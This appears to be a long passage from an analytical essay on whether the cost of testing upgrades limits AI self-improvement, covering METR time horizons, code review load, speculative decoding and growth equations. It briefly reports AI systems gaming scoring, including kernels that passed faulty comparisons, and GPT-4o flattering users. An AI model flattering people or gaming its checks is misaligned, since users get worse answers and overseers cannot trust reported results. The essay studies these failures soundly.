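One argument that testing can take little time or money is that an answer is often easier to check than to find. Nobody knows a practical way to find the two prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the same is true of many other tasks, including research, because reviewing a paper takes far less time than doing the work behind it. The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar argument in 2025,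 adding that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. For example, a set of test cases for a program takes time to write, but it can then check any number of attempts.

Small training runs can also stand in for large ones. As developers use more compute, a model's prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can compare two training methods by fitting a curve to each, which may reveal that one does worse on small models but would do better on large ones. This takes several runs per method, which can be done in parallel. The curves are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, which don't always improve as smoothly as the error falls.

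The comparison with factoring has a weakness. Two proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them, but a proposed upgrade often doesn't contain enough information to check it. An agent can write a new training rule in a minute, but the developer may need weeks of training to learn whether it helps. When most proposals fail, as they did in Karpathy's autoresearch run, most of the work of finding a good upgrade is checking bad ones, so it makes little sense to call checking the easier part.

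For kernels, proofs and many bug fixes, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and AI progress has been fastest on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

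### Prices of running the tests

Price trends give some support to both sides. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms alone accounting for a factor of about 3. But the price of running whichever model scored best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

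Suppose a developer's testing budget grows fourfold a year, as the compute for training notable models did. If a benchmark run costs three times as much each year, the developer can afford a third more runs than the year before. If it costs 18 times as much, the developer can afford fewer than a quarter as many. It's unclear which growth rate is closer to the true one, because the data include only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. The costs are also based on list prices, which include a profit that a developer doesn't pay when it tests its own model.

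Gundlach and colleagues expect iteration to slow if evaluation becomes much more expensive, partly because reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, needs many runs like those in an evaluation. A self-improvement loop could avoid the rising cost by testing upgrades on a model of fixed ability, which gets cheaper to run every year. But the gains would have to carry over to the strongest model, and many gains found on weaker models don't.

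### METR's tasks and the models that outgrew them

Evaluators can run out of suitable test tasks before they run out of money. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

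The larger collection was adequate for just over three months. On 8 May METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

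METR said that the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. But checking upgrades in a self-improvement loop usually means detecting smaller improvements. An April LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, predicted that METR's intervals would be too wide to show that Mythos was better than Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. A paired comparison would detect smaller improvements, but not on tasks that both versions always solve.

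Using task length as the unit of measurement also causes problems. METR gets most of its task lengths by timing skilled people, and those times are noisy. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one approach suggested that correcting for the noise could cut the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who treats equal multiples as equal progress could think that a loop had sped up or slowed down when it had only reached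 a different part of the scale.

### The work behind one evaluation

METR runs each model about 1,000 times, with six attempts at each task. These runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks down and some tasks need repair. Software and staff also look for runs in which the agent scored well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones. Most of the delay therefore comes from setup, repairs and human review, and better software might shorten it a great deal.

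New tasks take more work as models improve. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each task to measure how long it takes. That would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, without counting the design of the tasks. A large AI company could afford this, and 100 specialists could finish in about a week.

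Elapsed time becomes a bigger problem if task lengths have to keep doubling every four months to match the models. Each task would take 256 hours after one year and about 2,000 hours, a full working year, after two. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would then take around 205,000 hours. Hiring more people would not let the developer finish in a week, because each task would still take one person a year.

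Timing people shows how difficult a task is for them, but a developer can skip it when checking whether a new version beats the old one, which requires only tasks with reliable grading. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested having AI judges estimate how long tasks would take people, so that people wouldn't have to attempt them. The judges would first need calibrating, and their estimates would be least certain for tasks longer than any that people had been timed on.

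METR later extended its measurements. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published results for public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR thus needed about six months to get past the limit it had announced in May, which suggests that a measuring tool can catch up after falling behind the models.

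The same update gives reason to doubt that AI systems will soon write their own tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have set a high standard, and one round of results doesn't show how quickly models are improving at these tasks. Still, designing a good evaluation is close to what a self-improving system would have to do whenever it outgrew its old tests.

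### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Auditors have found faulty items in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which consist of software tasks. If a tenth of a benchmark's items accept only a wrong answer, a system that always answers correctly scores 90%. A version that scores 88% seems to have twelve points left to gain, but it can gain only two by answering correctly, because five-sixths of its failures are on faulty items. An upgrade that taught the system to give the expected wrong answers would raise its score, and the developer would probably adopt it.

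Sound test items can also mislead when they cover too little. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar material, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that the evidence for rapid progress also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data. This defends the long-run trend well, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two candidate models.

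A larger problem is that tasks a computer can grade tend to be tidier than real work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes AI look more capable than it is. He compares such benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so it can't establish the exact size of the gap. But it suggests that a loop guided by automatic scores could overestimate how much its upgrades help with research.

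Even trials with real users can miss a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, and users had seemed to like it in a limited trial. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measured results.

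That fault was partly one of conduct, which belongs with goal risk. It also made the model less competent, because a model that praises every business plan gives a worse answer to someone who asks whether theirs is sound. The user trial was bad at catching the fault because it measured approval, which flattery can increase. Wide release exposed the fault quickly, and OpenAI could go back to the earlier version. This supports the cheap-testing view's claim that mistakes are reversible, at least when a fault is common enough for many people to notice within days.

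### When review can't keep up

The last part of the brake argument is that people can't check work as fast as AI produces it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they are added to the codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

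Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase came from company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
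| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reduced human review and let AI reviewers cover most of the changes, so work did not pile up waiting for a reviewer, as it would have if human review had set the pace. Human reviewers still commented on about three pull requests a month, and they roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

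Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and suggests that much of the earlier human review prevented few serious faults. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be harder to maintain. The company also provided unusually good conditions for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it.

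AI helped more with new code than with old. In codebases started since 2022, output rose by about 44% when developers began using AI. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause, but the difference is consistent with Lehman's second law.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 code review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. An increase of that size could hardly cancel out a large speed-up in writing code. The paper also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests receive no review at all, and the 11.8% figure excludes those.

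Work inside an AI company more closely resembles recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up a system. OpenAI also reported that month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarises new estimates that OpenAI published in November. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which is part of checking, but much less often at launching them. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Someone who can't tell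 good results from bad ones at a glance has to check them all, so hidden mistakes take up more time than an agent that stops and reports a problem.

### What automation would take away

Automation could remove most of the human labour in routine testing. Agents can restart failed runs, repair test code, search records for cheating and do first reviews of code, and they already do some of this. They could probably also do much of the grading where a reliable answer exists. Designing a test for a new ability is harder to automate, judging by METR's November results, and so is deciding what an unexpected result means. Agents could take on these tasks too if models' judgement improves.

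Training and field trials take calendar time, no matter how many agents are available. Better algorithms or more chips could shorten a training run, though developers have tended to use such gains to train larger models. A field trial has to last as long as the behaviour it measures, unless a shorter test predicts the result.

Suppose that checking a new model takes 42 days of training, 14 days of evaluation and a 28-day field trial, one after another. If automation cuts the evaluation to the one day required for computing, the total falls from 84 days to 71, about 15%. If waiting for people's decisions had added 60 days, automating those decisions as well would cut the total from 144 days to 71, about half. The benefit depends on how much of the delay comes from people, and outsiders know little about that. METR's study of Anthropic examined possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the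 analysis, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

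## Speed-ups and extra copies as upgrades that need little checking

A developer doesn't need a field trial to check an upgrade that only makes a system give the same answers faster. This is an example of an output-preserving upgrade, which changes the system's speed, cost or number of copies but keeps the same output for every input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them "the same output" means that every possible answer keeps the same probability.

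Such an upgrade can fail by changing some outputs, or by saving no time or money. Timing the new version is enough to detect the second failure. The developer can detect the first by comparing the two versions' outputs, as with the port of Bun. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the old version's outputs serve as one. If the old version gets a proof wrong, the faster version should get it wrong in the same way. The comparison therefore works even on problems that no person can solve, which makes this class of upgrade an exception to the premise that checking gets harder as a system improves.

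Finding a difference in outputs also takes far fewer test items than measuring a small gain. Suppose the outputs involve no randomness and a faulty version gives a different output on a share *e* of inputs. The chance that *n* random inputs all miss the fault is (1 − *e*)^*n*, so about 3/*e* inputs will reveal it 95% of the time. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 inputs to find, while detecting a gain of 0.1 points takes 21 million paired items by Wu and colleagues' formula.

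The test inputs still have to include the kinds that occur in use, because fast code may work for common cases and fail for rare ones. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. An AI agent wrote new kernels for attention, the calculation by which a Transformer relates each part of a text to the others. It started from slow but general kernels, which still handled any case the new fast code didn't yet cover. The best existing kernels were the reference for both correct outputs and speed.

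### Speculative decoding, step by step

For one widely used speed-up, a proof replaces much of the testing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full run of the model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how a small draft model can guess several tokens ahead, so that the large model can evaluate all the guesses in one run. Each round has five steps.

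1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say five. At each position, it gives every possible token a probability *q*.
2. The large model runs once over the five guesses and gives its own probability *p* for every possible token at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts a guessed token if *p* is at least as large as *q*. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*.
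4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated more probable than the draft model did, in proportion to *p* − *q*.
5. If the program accepts all five guesses, it draws a sixth token from the large model's probabilities, which it already has.

Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model guesses "cat" 80% of the time, and the program accepts three-quarters of those guesses, so "cat" appears 60% of the time. The program replaces the rejected guesses, which are 20% of the total, with "dog". Together with the 20% of cases in which the draft model guessed "dog", that makes 40%. The same method works for any token to which the large model gives probability *p* and the draft model gives *q*. Accepted guesses produce the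 token with probability min(*p*, *q*) and replacements produce it with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), which add up to *p*.

The proof holds for any draft model, however bad. A self-improving system could therefore keep replacing its draft model and only have to time each new one, since a poor draft model can slow the system down but can't change its answers. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2.6 to 3.4 times on translation and 2.3 to 3.1 times on summarising, using an 11-billion-parameter model with a 77-million-parameter draft model. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently measured speed-ups of 2 to 2.5 times with a 70-billion-parameter model.

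The proof covers the rule but not the program that carries it out. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) wrote one from scratch and tested it. He first compared the acceptance rule with known probabilities in 50,000 trials for each of four cases, then ran the whole program on simple stand-in models. Finally, he compared about 9,200 tokens from real models with a similar number produced in the ordinary way. The program passed every test, although a sample of 9,200 tokens could miss a rare fault. The method made the model slower in three of his five laptop set-ups, which he could tell by timing it.

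Speculative decoding makes one copy faster but doesn't provide more copies, because each rejected guess wastes computation. If the draft model makes five guesses per round and the program accepts 80% of guesses, text arrives 3.69 times as fast but takes 1.63 times as many operations, ignoring the draft model's own computation. Speculative decoding helps when chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If every chip is already calculating at full capacity, it reduces the total amount of text they produce.

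Leviathan and colleagues also describe a looser rule, which lets a token appear with up to ten times its proper probability. It raised one speed-up from 2.5 times to 5 times. But it changes the outputs, so the developer has to check whether the answers are still good enough.

### Speed-ups that AI systems have found

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to score them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the pool from which the agent works. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that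 any speed-up of it could have saved.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The existing scheduler first filters out machines that can't run a job, and the rule only ranks the rest, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google tested the rule in a simulator and on recent data that AlphaEvolve's search had not used, then measured the savings after deployment.

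A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, work that had previously taken people months. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Better quality means different outputs, so Klarna's upgrade is not among the upgrades that need little checking, and the trained model needed to be tested. Google DeepMind gives no details of the tests behind either claim.

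Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that Anthropic gives each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, set in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

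This is good evidence that AI systems have become much better at finding speed-ups when a computer can check the results, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and production code has already had years of tuning. Anthropic also doesn't describe the correctness checks, so outsiders can't tell whether the faster code trains an identical model or one that is only good enough to pass the checks.

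### When the comparison itself is faulty

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, and claimed that it produced very large speed-ups. Outside users soon found that some of these speed-ups were partly due to faults in the evaluation, and Sakana acknowledged the problem.

A comparison of outputs could pass a kernel that does no work. Suppose a test runs the old kernel first and leaves its answer in memory. A new kernel that calculates nothing and returns whatever that memory contains will match the old one perfectly and finish almost at once. A search that rewards speed is likely to keep such a kernel if it produces one. The developer can prevent this by clearing the memory and running the two versions separately, but has to think of the problem first. An implausibly large speed-up is a useful warning, as EURISKO's suspiciously high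 score for H59 was.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends precautions against this kind of failure. The paper used AlphaEvolve to design tools that monitor a model, and found that results on held-out measures lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was improving. It advises starting with a small run, tracking measures that the search doesn't try to improve, and making the evaluation robust before a longer run.

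### Rounding and quantisation

Many speed-ups change the order of a calculation's steps but not the mathematics. This can change the result slightly because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

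These differences are usually tiny, but a language model can magnify them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small change may reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Chordiya found that changing the number of tokens his software processed together could cause such a reversal, even without speculative decoding. Because of such differences, Chen and colleagues claim only that their method preserves the large model's probabilities "within hardware numerics".

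Developers therefore allow small differences. In *ForgeKernel* (2026), for example, each AI-written kernel has to match a reference within a set tolerance. This test is still quick, but somebody has to decide how much difference is harmless. Small differences can also add up over many upgrades, so the developer should compare every version with the original reference.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and often time. It changes the model itself, and the developer accepts some difference in the outputs in exchange. The developer can check the new version against the old one by comparing their probabilities for each token, without grading any answers. If the probabilities at each step differ by at most *d* in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens), the probabilities of whole answers of *n* tokens differ by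 at most *nd*. Any success rate that depends only on the answer can therefore fall by at most *nd*.

If *d* = 0.0001, the success rate on answers of 100 tokens can fall by at most 1 percentage point. For a research session of 10,000 tokens, the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Most differences are harmless, so the actual loss will usually be far smaller, but on long tasks the developer has to measure it with ordinary tests.

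Those tests can miss a serious fault. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. Its ordinary evaluations hadn't shown the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of the bugs affected a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely next tokens, and appeared only under some conditions. Anthropic replaced the method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed. The case weakens the claim that speed-ups need little checking, since a comparison on a test machine may not reproduce the conditions under which the system serves users.

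| Upgrade | Effect on outputs | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Same probabilities, apart from rounding | Proof of the rule, tests of the code |
| Faster kernel | Same apart from rounding | Comparison with a reference kernel |
| Quantised weights | Slightly different | Comparison of probabilities, then benchmarks |
| Smaller model with the same benchmark score | Different | Full tests of its abilities |
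| Extra copy | Same for each copy | Comparison of the files |

### What a thousand copies add

An extra copy of a working system needs no competence check. A computer can confirm in seconds or minutes that the copied files match the originals, and if the software and hardware are also the same, the copy will be as capable as the original. But a team of copies is a new system, and a developer can't assume that a thousand copies will do ten times as much useful research as a hundred.

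Extra copies of a model may add little to checking because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three checkers each misjudge 10% of upgrades independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Similarly, the economist Phil Trammell writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training the copies differently. But training changes a copy's weights, so the developer would then have to check its competence again.

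Trammell also argues that standard growth models overestimate the value of extra researchers. In these models, progress can become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. But a robot factory could add any number of today's engineers, he argues, and its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

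In his model, useful research effort is limited either by the available labour and computing or by "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. This technology includes tools for dividing research into separate tasks and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of agents. He distinguishes three cases for AI that fully automates its own research.

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, an explosion happens just as it would in the standard model.
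- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Unlike members of a human team, copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Hardly anyone has measured the limit, so he doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the size at which the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

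### Could speed-ups and copies drive a takeoff alone?

Suppose that AI systems already do all the work of AI research. An upgrade that halves the computing needed per token without changing the outputs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next such upgrade. Each researcher is as capable as before, so the developer has to check almost nothing beyond the speed and whether the outputs match. If each doubling takes less time than the last, research effort could grow explosively without anyone testing a more capable successor. Ray Solomonoff's early model of AI progress had a similar feedback loop, in which faster AI led to further speed-ups.

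Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this argument some support, estimating that the efficiency of both training and running large language models has doubled about every six months. But Forethought counts any new system that does "approximately the same thing" with less computing, including a smaller model that matches its predecessor's benchmark score. Such a model gives different answers and may be worse at tasks the benchmark doesn't test. Much of the past gain also came from changes that altered the model's outputs, including the switch to the Transformer. Upgrades that preserve outputs have therefore probably improved efficiency more slowly than this estimate suggests.

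These speed-ups may also run out. If a program uses 40% of a chip's maximum speed, perfect code for the same calculation can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that, for a given draft model, speculative decoding has the fewest rejections possible within a broad family of methods that preserve the output probabilities. Further gains have to come from elsewhere, such as better draft models. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), a new attention kernel processed 7.3% more data per second on average than a highly tuned predecessor, but was 1.5% slower in one common use.

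Better mathematics can also reduce the number of steps. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. Anyone can verify the new method with algebra, but it saves only about 2% of the multiplications at that size. New chips and architectures create more opportunities for speed-ups, since the first code written for them is often slow, but then the supply of speed-ups depends on changes that need expensive tests.

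The other main objection is that faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, so training runs and field trials still limit how soon one generation can follow another. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar limit for a feedback loop. *R* is the strength of the feedback from an improvement divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and *τ* is the time before an improvement benefits later research. If *R* stays above 1, the rate at which a small extra gain grows approaches (ln *R*)/*τ* as research effort increases. With *R* = 2 and a delay of six months, the gain can double at most once every six months, however many AI researchers there are.

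Defenders of a fast takeoff can answer that speed-ups also apply to the code that trains models. If faster code halves the training time, the limit falls too. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to shorten experiments and training runs repeatedly. How much time this can save depends on how many steps of an experiment must run in sequence.

Speed-ups also reduce the computing needed to check other upgrades. If a model needs half as much computing per token, the developer can run twice as many benchmark items on the same chips in the same time. A self-improving system could begin with upgrades that don't change its outputs, then use the computing they save to test changes to its architecture or training. The first implementation of a successful change will probably be slow, so the system can then look for speed-ups again.

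## How checking costs change the speed of the feedback loop

A growth equation can show when checking merely slows the feedback loop and when it stops growth from accelerating. The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a version for AI systems that can do AI research as well as people:

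d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the efficiency of the AI systems, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of computing. d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *C* is the computing available to run AI researchers, so *CA* is the total amount of AI labour. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
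- *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. With *λ* = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast.
- *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With *β* = 0.5, the percentage growth that a constant workforce achieves falls by about 29% each time efficiency doubles.

The powers of *A* add up to 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is the *E* in the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Growth accelerates if *E* is above 1, which happens when the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In the example, *λ*/*β* is 1.2 and *E* is 1.1, so growth accelerates only gently.

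The equation accounts for growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Forethought treats it as something of a lower bound because a real system could improve in both ways.

### A fixed share and a rising share

The equation has no term for checking. Adding one gives two results, which follow from simple algebra and are not Forethought's own.

In the first case, checking always takes a share *s* of research effort. This leaves (1 − *s*)*CA* of labour for new work, so the rate of progress is (1 − *s*)^*λ* times the rate without checking. This factor doesn't depend on *A*, so growth follows the same curve more slowly. If *λ* = 0.6, progress runs at 66% of full speed when checking takes half of all effort, and at 25% when it takes 90%. Progress falls by a smaller proportion than the labour for new work does because a smaller workforce duplicates less work.

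In the second, checking takes a larger share as the system improves. If *A* starts at 1 and the share of effort left for new work falls as *A*^(−*c*), the labour left is *C* × *A*^(1 − *c*) and the powers of *A* add up to 1 + *λ*(1 − *c*) − *β*. Growth then accelerates only if

*c* < 1 − *β*/*λ*

With *λ*/*β* = 1.2, the limit is one sixth. At that limit, the share of effort left for new work falls to 68% after a tenfold rise in efficiency and to 32% after a thousandfold rise. If the share falls faster than this, growth stops accelerating.

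A toy example from Forethought's 2025 report on software-driven intelligence explosions illustrates the second result. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. The next doubling takes three papers and the one after that 4.5, but each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. The doublings therefore take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months.

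If checking cuts the share of the researchers' time left for writing papers by a quarter with each doubling, two researchers do the work of 1.5 and take 2 months to write the three papers. Every later doubling also takes 2 months, so growth is exponential. If the share falls by a third each time, each doubling takes an eighth longer than the one before.

Checking ends the acceleration permanently only if its share of research effort keeps rising until it takes up almost all of it. If the share rises from 10% to 80% and then stays there, it eventually has the same effect as a fixed share. With *λ* = 0.6, progress at any given efficiency is then about 41% as fast as it would be with checking at 10%, but the loop can accelerate again. The dispute is therefore about whether checking's share keeps rising with capability.

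The earlier evidence on whether *c* is above zero is mixed. Tests of the strongest models have become more expensive, and smaller gains take more evidence to confirm, which suggests that it is. But upgrades that don't change a system's outputs need little checking, however capable the system becomes.

### How large a rise the loop could absorb

Estimates of *λ*/*β* from past research show how much room there might be. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for five kinds of software, as reported by Forethought, and adds the limit on *c* that each implies.

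| Kind of software | *λ*/*β* | Limit on *c* | Effort left for new work at the limit, after *A* rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | No acceleration even without checks | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 | 81% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.71 | 19% |

These estimates are uncertain. The one for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile), so the data can't establish whether growth would accelerate even if checks took no effort. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4, partly because the historical data leave out some gains in capability. It lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for a period in which the amount of hardware stays fixed. At the top of that range, *c* could be as high as one half. Below 1, growth would fail to accelerate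 even without checks.

Adding the whole burden of checking to these estimates would also be a mistake. Researchers tested their ideas during the years the data cover, and if testing took a growing share of their effort, *β* already includes some of that growth. *c* should include only a rise in that share beyond the past trend. This makes it easier to defend the view that testing takes little effort, although a system that works much faster than people could also depart from the trend.

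Progress can be fast even when it isn't accelerating. In another of Forethought's examples, *λ*/*β* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together give a roughly 30-fold gain in less than a year.

### Computing for experiments

So far, AI labour has been the only research input that grows. But most upgrades to a model need experiments, which use computing too. A simple way to include them is to let research output depend on

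(computing for experiments)^*ε* × (labour)^(1 − *ε*)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed while AI labour grows with *A*, output grows only as *A*^(1 − *ε*). This has the same effect on growth as a rising checking burden with *c* = *ε*.

Spending shares give a rough estimate of *ε*. If a company divides its budget efficiently between two inputs, the share it spends on each matches that input's contribution to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing accounts for most of the rest, *ε* is about two-thirds, and growth accelerates only if *λ*/*β* is above 3. Of the five estimates in the table, only the one for logic problems is above 3.

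The best reply is that more efficient training also lets the same chips run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments doubles whenever efficiency doubles, the limit disappears. If each 1% rise in efficiency brings *k*% more useful experiments, then *c* = *ε*(1 − *k*). With *λ*/*β* = 1.2 and *ε* = 2/3, growth accelerates only if *k* is above 0.75, meaning that the number of useful experiments grows more than three-quarters as fast as efficiency.

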